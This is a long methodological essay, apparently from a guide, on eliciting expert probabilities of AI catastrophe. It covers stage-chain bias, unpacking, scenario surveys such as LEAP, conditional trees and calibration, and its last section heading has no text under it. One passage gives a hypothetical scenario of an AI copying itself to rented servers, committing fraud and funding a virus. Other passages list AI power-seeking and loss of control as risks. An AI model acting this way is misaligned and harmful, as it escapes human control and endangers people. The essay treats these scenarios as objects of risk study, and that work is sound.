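*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that breaking an event into stages can make its estimated probability too low, for several reasons. His main example comes from American politics. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee, gave each one 50%, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

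Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the later stages as they looked in August 2015. Silver should have pictured them in a world where Trump had already won months of contests, which would have been strong evidence that Trump was a better candidate than Silver thought.

A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong candidates have a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, and weak ones have a 10% chance. Seen from the start, every stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying six halves gives 1.6%. The correct answer is

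0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

which is 17 times higher. A candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so the second stage deserves 82%, and the later ones deserve nearly 90%. A forecaster has to imagine being surprised, and to change her mind as much as she would if the surprise were real. Yudkowsky thinks people find this hard even when they know they should do it.

In an AI chain, the hidden factor might be how competently governments and companies respond to danger. If AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably ignored a series of smaller accidents, and are more likely to mishandle the next stage too. Carlsmith also suggests that very rapid AI progress could link several premises.

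A chain also leaves out every route that skips one of its steps. Carlsmith's examples include developers deploying a dangerous system by accident, or building one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. The product of his step probabilities is therefore a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for the missing routes. The adjusted figure still excludes catastrophes caused by people misusing AI. One reviewer, Eli Lifland, put Carlsmith's scenario at 30% and existential catastrophe of any kind from AI at 35–40%.

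Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that people tend to give middling probabilities. Someone who hesitates to go above 80% or 90% can push the estimate for any event towards zero by listing enough stages. To match the markets, a forecaster would have needed to give Trump about a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. Those figures would have sounded reckless to anyone who had read about overconfidence. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that such arguments may sound more persuasive to people who know about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone.

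### Carlsmith's reply

Soares applied these objections to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so the overall probability for n steps will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, and Soares worries that it reflects the method more than the evidence.

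Carlsmith had tried to guard against this. His appendix has a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. But he wrote it after getting used to the six-premise version, and he adjusted the figures to make the two agree, so the match is not an independent check. He also restated the premises in terms of how humanity would avoid the catastrophe, and put the probability of avoiding it at 95%.

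Soares was unimpressed by the reversed version, because humanity still survives if any one of the steps fails. He proposed a chain in which survival requires several steps. For example, people might need to have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem might need to be fairly easy, and researchers might need to take it seriously. Someone might give these steps probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. The same caution in estimating each step would then produce a 77.5% chance of doom.

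Carlsmith replied that this depends on whether survival needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, and the probabilities of those cases have to be added to the total. He thinks some events are more conjunctive than others, meaning that they require more things to happen together. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who estimated the probability of that without breaking it up would probably overlook how much it requires. He also writes in the comments on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole can hide its conjunctions.

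He also proposes that when one factor strongly affects several steps, the organiser should make that factor a separate premise. For example, Silver could have estimated how likely Trump was to be a very effective campaigner, and then estimated Trump's chances if he was and if he wasn't.

I would not say the name "fallacy" refutes anything, since the chain rule is a theorem.

Soares tested on himself how much the number of steps changes the answer. His three-step figures (85%, 95% and 95%) multiply to 77%, and his quick figures for the six premises multiply to 69%. Doubling the number of steps lowered his answer, but his six-step figure is still about 14 times Carlsmith's. The length of the chain explains little of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Most of it comes from different beliefs about AI, such as whether society would learn from early accidents.

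### Lists of causes

Lists of alternative routes produce the opposite bias. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) argues that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that a more detailed description usually gets a higher probability. The paper calls adding such detail "unpacking".

In one of their experiments, some participants judged the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes, and gave an average of 58%. Others separately judged three categories that together cover the same deaths: heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%). Those figures add up to 73%.

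The effect could be much larger for a rare event, because respondents may be unwilling to give less than 1% to anything on the list. Suppose an organiser names ten separate ways AI could cause extinction, and a sceptic gives each one 1%. The total is close to 10%, even if she would have given 0.1% to extinction from AI as a whole.

People tend to assign too little probability to routes that are missing from the list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, and estimated how many of every 100 such failures each branch caused. The full tree had six named branches and one for "all other problems". Some students saw a pruned tree, without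 the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief.

Students with the full tree gave 7.8% to "all other problems" and 39% to the three branches missing from the pruned tree. Students with the pruned tree should therefore have given "all other problems" 46.8%. They gave it only about twice 7.8% and spread the rest of the 39% over the branches they could see, even though they had been told that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

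Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. *Fault Trees*, by the same researchers (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reprinted in 2012), reports that splitting one branch into two made people consider its problems more important.

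Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people give "all other problems" too little probability: the missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully. AI experts have an extra difficulty because they have no past AI catastrophes to remember, whereas a mechanic can remember cars that failed for reasons not on the diagram.

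Splitting a catastrophe into more steps therefore tends to lower the estimated probability, while listing more routes to it tends to raise the estimate. Readers can check for this by counting the steps behind a very low figure or the routes behind a high one.

### Whether decomposition improves accuracy

People who judge an event as a whole make mistakes too. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974, as quoted on the blog Farnam Street, that people tend to overestimate how likely an event is when it needs several things to happen, and underestimate it when the event can happen in several ways. This happens because they start from the probability of a single step and don't adjust far enough.

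The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel showed this with bets on coloured marbles. Most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a 90% red bag to betting on one red marble from a half-red bag, even though the run of seven has only a 48% chance. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on at least one red marble in seven draws from a 10% red bag, although that bet wins 52% of the time.

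Decomposition would have corrected both choices, because the participants knew the probability of each draw exactly. It also helps with some quantities that people have to guess. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by multiplying estimates of their parts. Multiplying gave more accurate answers when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but it often made answers worse for other quantities.

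Decomposition works when people know more about the parts of a quantity than about the whole, so being very unsure about AI catastrophe is not enough reason to use it. Forecasters may know more about Carlsmith's first two premises, because they can use trends in AI research and investment. It is much less clear that they know more about premise 5, since nobody has experienced a trillion-dollar AI accident or its aftermath. The decomposition experiments tested ordinary quantities with known answers, so they give only indirect support for using chains to estimate tail events.

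A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, who recalled on Facebook that the top forecasters there used this method all the time. They mostly forecast events a year or less away, so they would soon have seen from the results if a chain had too many steps.

### Ranges instead of single figures

An expert who writes 40% for a step may mean anything from "almost exactly 40%" to "I have no idea". Some analysts therefore replace each figure with a range. A computer picks a random value from each step's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Froolow's 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk* applied this approach to Carlsmith's premises and argued that a moderate average can result from many possible worlds with very little risk and a few with a great deal.

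A simple example produces the same pattern. Suppose an expert thinks each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the computer picks each value independently, the average product is 1.6%, the same as if every step had a probability of 50%. The median product is only 0.07%. More than half of the average comes from the one run in 64 in which every step gets 90%.

The estimate should remain the average, even though the median is lower, because the average is the fair price for a bet on the catastrophe for someone who doesn't know which of the possible worlds is real. The range shows that learning more about the steps would probably lower the estimate, but could also raise it to 53%.

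The simulation also picked the six values separately, as if learning about one step gave no information about the others, and its precise output can hide this weakness. If the same unknown fact decides whether all six are 10% or 90%, the situation is the same as with the strong and weak candidates, and the average is 27% instead of 1.6%. Carlsmith tried a rough simulation of this kind and noted that sampling fails to capture some correlations. An organiser who uses ranges should ask experts which uncertainties are correlated, and run the simulation with and without those correlations.

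### Risk models for particular harms

Since 2025, researchers have written out chains for more specific harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six risks step by step, including biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, and sudden and gradual loss of control. Each chain runs from a hazard to an event to its consequences. For weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a biological or other agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

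Chin's pathways are qualitative, but an organiser can ask experts for a number at each step. Having experts estimate the whole chain twice, with and without the AI system, helps because the difference measures what AI contributes. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try to make a biological weapon each year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that a group succeeds in making one | 1% | 3% |
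| Chance that it then releases the weapon | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the release kills over a million people | 10% | 10% |
| Expected catastrophes per year | 0.0025 | 0.012 |

On these figures, AI raises the rate from one catastrophe every 400 years to one about every 83 years. The increase comes from only two steps, where safeguards on the AI system could help most.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published models of this kind for cyberattacks in December 2025. It asked experts to estimate how AI systems with given scores on tests of hacking skill would change the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage they do. Estimates like these have a better basis than most of Carlsmith's premises, because there are records of real attacks and researchers can test how much an AI system helps. But a chain that ends in a million deaths is several steps short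 of extinction, and there is no such evidence for the remaining steps.

### Estimating the whole, then the parts

Since direct estimates and chains go wrong in different ways, an organiser should collect both and ask each expert to deal with the difference.

1. Ask for the probability of the whole event first. An expert who has just multiplied six numbers will anchor on the product.
2. Ask for three to six steps, each defined as carefully as the outcome itself. Before each step, the expert writes two or three sentences on how the earlier ones probably came about, and what that reveals about the world.
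3. Ask how likely the catastrophe is to happen by a route that skips at least one of the steps, and add this to the product.
4. Show the expert both totals, ask which figures to change and why, and keep the original answers, as when comparing percentages with odds.

The organiser could show an expert a message like this:

> You put the whole event at 10%. Your four steps multiply to 2%, and you gave another 1% to other routes, for a total of 3%. To reach 10%, your steps would have to average about 55% instead of 38%. Would you raise any of the steps, add a missing route, or lower your original 10%?

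Giving the required average helps because the gap between 3% and 10% looks large, while a rise from 38% to 55% in each step may look small. If an expert finds 55% just as believable, her step estimates are too imprecise to determine the total. If 55% seems too high for every step, and she can't think of another route to the catastrophe, she has a good reason to lower her first answer.

With enough participants, the organiser can also measure the bias by randomly assigning half of them a three-step chain and the other half a six-step version of the same chain. If the six-step group's products are much lower but the two groups' direct estimates are similar, the number of steps probably caused the difference. Good Judgment made a more limited check when it asked its superforecasters whether their direct estimates differed from their products, and in which direction.

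## Asking about scenarios and early signs

In scenario mapping, the organiser describes a few distinct futures, rather than a single chain of steps to catastrophe, and asks experts how likely each future is and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. An expert who cannot put a number on AI risk as a whole may find it easier to estimate separately how fast AI will improve and how dangerous it would be at that speed. The organiser can also ask which events in the next few years would change the experts' minds, and so compare a forecast about 2100 with evidence that arrives much sooner.

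### Scenarios with and without probabilities

Many scenarios have no probabilities attached, because planners write them to make people consider futures they would otherwise overlook. *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a workshop whose main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including one in which developers build AGI or superintelligence within five years. A government can do this without deciding how likely each future is. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) want planners to go beyond both probability and plausibility. The pathways that Chin maps from hazard to harm are also useful, because they include environmental and geopolitical risks that someone who had thought only about rogue AI would have missed.

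Scenarios written for planning can overlap and leave gaps. "AI causes mass unemployment" and "two nuclear powers fight over chip factories" are both worth planning for, but both could happen, or neither, so an organiser cannot add up their probabilities. If scenarios are to carry probabilities, the organiser has to write them so that exactly one must come true. Planners also choose scenarios because they are instructive, so a report full of alarming ones is not evidence that an alarming future is likely.

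### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked for probabilities under different scenarios in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that began in 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the main results of the ninth survey (Wave 9), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that, by each of three dates, an AI-related catastrophe will have killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They gave estimates assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and estimates assuming rapid progress.

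| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute wrote full descriptions, with a moderate scenario in between, for the panel's first survey. They appear in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) and run to about two pages. Some of the details are:

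| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature well but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated laboratories with human assistants quickly improve existing technology | AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an expert 8 hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
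| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if the AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional was in 2025. Panellists pick the scenario that matches best overall, so "slow" also covers futures with much less progress than it describes. Progress could also be uneven, with AI that is brilliant at research but robots that are clumsy, so two experts who both assume "rapid progress" may be imagining rather different worlds.

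The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher under rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. Some of the extra risk may come from other features of a world with rapid progress, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, so slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk to a fifth. To estimate the effect of a slowdown, an organiser would have to ask about a specific policy that causes one.

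Respondents' written reasons suggest that speed itself matters. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would kill as much as 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

The panel also forecast catastrophes of the same size from any cause, and the institute calculated what share of each respondent's total risk came from AI. The median share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. In the rapid scenario, the median risk by 2100 was 10% from AI and 15% from all causes, which leaves about 5 percentage points for other causes. In the slow scenario, a 2% risk from AI and a 30% share imply a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5 points. AI's share therefore seems to be higher in the rapid scenario because AI is more dangerous, while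 other risks stay much the same. This inference is rough, since the medians may come from different people.

The share also depends on what respondents count as AI-related. Some who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. On that view, almost any future nuclear war would count, even if AI played only a small part in starting it.

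### Combining the scenarios

To get an overall probability, an analyst multiplies the risk in each scenario by the probability of that scenario and adds the results. This is the law of total probability. If C is the catastrophe,

P(C) = P(slow) × P(C | slow) + P(moderate) × P(C | moderate) + P(rapid) × P(C | rapid)

The institute's summary of Wave 9 doesn't include the probabilities of the scenarios or the risk in the moderate one, so the example below uses invented figures for both. For the risks by 2100 in the other two scenarios, it uses the panel's medians.

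| Scenario | Probability (invented) | Risk by 2100 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 40% | 4% (invented) | 1.6% |
| Rapid | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.4% |

Rapid progress has a 20% chance in this example but accounts for almost half of the risk. If an expert shifted 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress, the total risk would rise to 6%. If she kept the original probabilities for each scenario but thought rapid progress carried a 30% risk, the total would be 8.4%. Scenario mapping can therefore show whether two people disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how dangerous a given pace would be.

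Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same three scenarios to separate these disagreements in forecasts of economic growth, employment and inequality. They asked experts for the probability of each scenario, forecasts assuming each one occurred, and an overall forecast. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from beliefs about the pace of progress. The same analysis for catastrophe would show policymakers whether the pace of AI progress or the effects of highly capable AI need more research.

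An expert's total risk must lie between her lowest and highest scenario risks, however she weights the scenarios. With 2% for slow, 10% for rapid and something in between for moderate, it must be between 2% and 10%. The AI experts in the XPT gave a median of 12% for the same size of catastrophe in 2022, which is above the rapid figure. They were different people answering four years earlier, so nobody was necessarily inconsistent, but the two surveys do not agree well.

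The 4.4% in the example is also not an estimate of what the median expert believes overall. As with chains of steps, combining a group's medians can give a different answer from combining each person's figures first. Take three invented experts and, for simplicity, only two scenarios:

| Expert | Probability of rapid | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
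| B | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3.0% |
| C | 90% | 6% | 10% | 9.6% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 10% | 3.0% |

An analyst who combined the medians in the bottom row would get 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%, or 6%, which is twice the true median. Using means would also overstate the risk. The mean overall risk is 5.2%, but combining the means of the other columns gives 7.2%. The expert who fears rapid progress most also thinks it least likely, and that connection is lost when each column is averaged separately. An organiser should calculate each expert's overall risk, show it to them, and only then combine the results across experts.

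### When a share of votes is not a probability

The scenarios' probabilities are easy to misreport, as LEAP's first report showed. It originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the survey had actually asked the experts what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to the progress made.

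The answer to that is a share of votes. Suppose one respondent is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both expect an average share of 25%, but only the second thinks rapid progress is possible. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 45% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 45% chance of winning.

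The institute corrected its report later that month to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but the survey didn't ask for the probabilities of the scenarios, so they remain unknown. It is also unclear how respondents understood the question, which came with pages of description. One superforecaster on the panel said publicly that he had misread it. If many others did the same, the 23% mixes vote shares with probabilities.

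The institute asked about votes because nobody can objectively settle whether progress was "rapid". In December 2030 it can ask the panel to choose a scenario, then grade the forecasts against the result. An organiser who wants to learn what respondents believe and also grade their forecasts should ask two questions, one about the respondent's own probability for each scenario and one about how they expect the panel to vote. Karger and Kuusela's survey, published four months after the correction, asked for the probabilities directly.

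The same critic objected that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress. The institute holds that anyone who expects less should choose "slow" as the nearest match. That is logically sound, but reading three descriptions of impressive AI may still make such progress seem normal. Respondents may also drift towards giving each scenario a third of the probability, as they do with any set of options. Adding a scenario in which AI barely improves would show how much the answers depend on the choices offered.

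### Why detailed stories seem more likely

Adding a detail to a story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged, because the detail also has to be true. People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, an error Tversky and Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

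Some critics think that participants took "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. That explanation works less well for another of the 1983 experiments, in which different people saw the two versions. The participants were 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting conference. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the narrower event seem more than three times as likely.

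AI scenarios are open to the same bias. A story in which an AI system copies itself to rented servers, earns money by fraud and pays a laboratory to make a virus is easier to believe than "AI causes extinction", though it is only one of many ways that could happen. An organiser who puts such a story before a question may raise the expert's estimate without providing new evidence.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the result it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported an experiment with householders who were about to be offered cable television. Some heard about its benefits, and others imagined enjoying them.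 About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them. Subscribing is a behaviour rather than a stated probability, but the difference shows how strong the effect of imagining can be.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Sherman and colleagues had students imagine catching a disease. When the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and tiredness, imagining them made the disease seem more likely. When they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, trying to imagine them made it seem less likely. A catastrophe that depends on an unfamiliar technology might also be hard to picture, so asking experts to imagine one may not always inflate their estimates.

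Scenario questions can change answers on everyday subjects too. Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024), in *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*, asked American households about future inflation both with scenarios and with fixed ranges to fill in. The same people's answers implied different probabilities in the two formats. The difference was smaller but still noticeable for unemployment.

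LEAP's format partly protects against the conjunction fallacy, because panellists choose the nearest of three scenarios and don't have to believe every detail. Readers may still quote the probability that a scenario is the nearest match as the probability that everything in it will happen, including details such as prizewinning novels and plumbing robots. An organiser can measure the effect of detail by giving half the experts a one-sentence version of each scenario. For a second comparison, the organiser can also ask for the overall risk before anyone reads the scenarios.

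### Dividing the risk among scenarios

Some surveys use scenarios to find out which kinds of catastrophe worry experts most. They can ask about each scenario separately or ask respondents to divide a fixed total among the scenarios, and the choice affects the result.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, took the separate approach in a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk under a business-as-usual scenario. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. According to the announcement, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. In a second scenario, with "pragmatic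 mitigations", five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

Taken together, these figures are very high. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, over the much longer period to the end of 2050. The risks in the Delphi study overlap, so the true combined figure may be well below 85%, and intangible harms could make its definition of catastrophe easier to meet than LEAP's. Even so, we should expect inflated answers when people judge 24 separate items, because a long list of causes tends to raise the total.

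Dividing a fixed total among the scenarios avoids that problem. In an earlier survey, researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and judged how likely each scenario was to be responsible. The shares must add up to 100% however many scenarios the organiser lists, though respondents may lean towards giving each an equal share. The organiser then multiplies each share by the respondent's overall estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe to get the scenario's probability.

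That survey also defined AI catastrophe too broadly. It counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One of its organisers confirmed to a reader that this included catastrophes from using too little AI as well as too much. A plague that a better AI system would have stopped could therefore count as an AI catastrophe, even though a government would need the opposite policy to prevent a catastrophe caused by too much AI.

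### Building a conditional tree

None of these scenarios shows an expert when to change her mind. A conditional tree does this by branching at events that may or may not happen, with a new estimate of the risk at the end of each branch. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, built them at the Forecasting Research Institute for the question of whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, using the XPT's limit of 5,000 survivors. They worked in four stages:

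1. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would raise it a lot. Most trees had three such events, at successively later dates.
2. A separate team of question writers turned the suggestions into 75 questions that a judge could resolve. For example, an interviewee worried that AI would lock people out of control of their own lives. The finished question asks, among other things, whether AI systems will freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for a year or more by 2030.
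3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which helped the researchers choose a shortlist.
4. The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 experts who were worried about AI answered a few each. They estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

Many of the forecasters struggled with the last stage. If c is the early event and U is extinction, coherent answers must satisfy

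P(U) ≥ P(c) × P(U | c)

Someone who gives the event a 20% chance, and extinction a 5% chance if the event happens, must give extinction at least a 1% chance overall. Forecasters often started with a lower figure than their other answers implied, which is another instance of the conjunction fallacy. The survey software flagged the inconsistency and prompted them to revise.

### Measuring what an early sign is worth

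An event can be a poor sign because it would hardly change anyone's estimate, or because it will almost certainly not happen. McCaslin and colleagues combined both considerations in a measure called value of information (VOI):

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

Here D measures how far an estimate has moved from p to q:

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

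Value of information (VOI) is how much a forecaster expects her logarithmic score for extinction to improve if she learns whether the event happened. The researchers divide it by the maximum possible gain, which would come from learning now whether extinction will happen. The result is the percentage of her uncertainty about extinction that learning about the event would remove on average.

One superforecaster in the study put extinction at 0.1%. He gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of money, voting, travel or the internet by 2030. He said that if this happened, his estimate of extinction would rise to 10%. If it did not, his estimate would fall to about 0.05%. His answers give the question a score of 25%. A hypothetical event that had a 40% chance of happening and would raise his estimate from 0.1% to 0.15% would score only about 1%, despite being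 80 times as likely.

The coherence rule also limits how much a likely event can raise an expert's estimate of a catastrophe, because P(U | c) cannot be more than P(U) divided by P(c). An expert who gives a 62% chance to LEAP's major harm event by 2050 can raise her estimate of any later catastrophe by a factor of at most 1.6 if that event occurs. If she expects to raise it by much more, her present estimate of the catastrophe is too low or her probability for the event is too high.

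### Which signs were most informative

The table gives the average score for some of the questions in the study.

| Early sign | Sceptical superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or the internet, by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
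| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think that small groups could soon make an extinction-level pathogen cheaply, by 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| High spending on AI, with alignment looking very hard and little political attention to safety, by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AGI that passes tests of alignment, by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters, whose average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.25%, learned most from concrete harm, while the experts, who averaged about 17%, learned most from signs about alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A lack of aligned AGI by 2070 raised the experts' average estimate by half but lowered the superforecasters' by a fifth, perhaps because the superforecasters took it to mean that there would be no AGI at all.

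These rankings are fragile. The forecaster in the worked example accounts for most of the superforecasters' 3.6%, and no two questions in the table differ by a statistically significant amount. The shortlist was also poorly chosen for the experts. Colleagues who knew the experts' views rated the candidate questions for them. A question picked at random from those that these colleagues and the superforecasters had rated poorly came second among the experts' signs for 2030.

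There is better evidence that the interviews produced more useful questions than forecasting websites do. The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in forty. Popular questions about AI-made films and chess scored almost zero. The websites' users were not trying to find signs of extinction, so their questions were easy to beat, but the result suggests that policymakers should not rely on popular questions for early warning.

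Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the probability of extinction for every combination of four signs. Their estimate would be 10.7 times its present level if all four happened and about 0.3 times that level if none did. The average estimate in this exercise was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% several months earlier. Two people had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have caused the increases.

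But those two changes could raise the seven-person average to only about 0.8%. The rest of the increase probably came from the arithmetic, because the researchers averaged the scenarios' probabilities and the risks within them separately, then combined the averages. They could have avoided this by calculating each person's total before averaging. They could also have measured the effect of the exercise itself by asking some forecasters to repeat their estimates without working through the scenarios.

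The signs dated 2030 will allow a further test. Once it is known which signs appeared, the institute can ask the same people for new estimates and compare them with the estimates they said they would give. An organiser who wants to run this test should record two estimates from each person in advance, one for if the sign appears and one for if it does not. The average of the two, weighted by the person's probabilities that the sign will and will not appear, must equal their present estimate. An expert who would become more worried if a sign appeared must therefore become at least slightly less worried if it did not.

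## Training experts and testing their calibration

The early signs in a conditional tree may take years to appear. In the meantime, an organiser can train experts to give better probabilities and test them on questions that already have answers. Training seems to help a little with ordinary probabilities such as 20% or 70%, but there is hardly any evidence that it helps with the very low probabilities that many people give for AI extinction.

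### What calibration training involves

In the simplest kind of training, a person answers a question, states how confident they are, and finds out whether they were right. After a few hundred questions, the trainer compares the person's stated confidence with how often they were right. Someone who gave 100 answers with 90% confidence and got only 75 right learns that when they feel 90% sure, they are right about 75% of the time.

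*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes a calibration training app built with Open Philanthropy. The app has thousands of questions on trivia, simple mathematics, politics and other subjects. Users see a score after each prediction, and a curve that compares their confidence with how often they were right.

Other courses also teach methods, such as starting from a base rate or averaging several estimates, and warn about common biases. Training before a formal elicitation can be much shorter. In *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017), an expert heard about anchoring and other biases, then practised on three quantities, including the rent of a one-bedroom home in Sheffield. Such practice makes an expert familiar with the procedure, but three questions are too few to show whether the expert is well calibrated.

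### Practice with feedback

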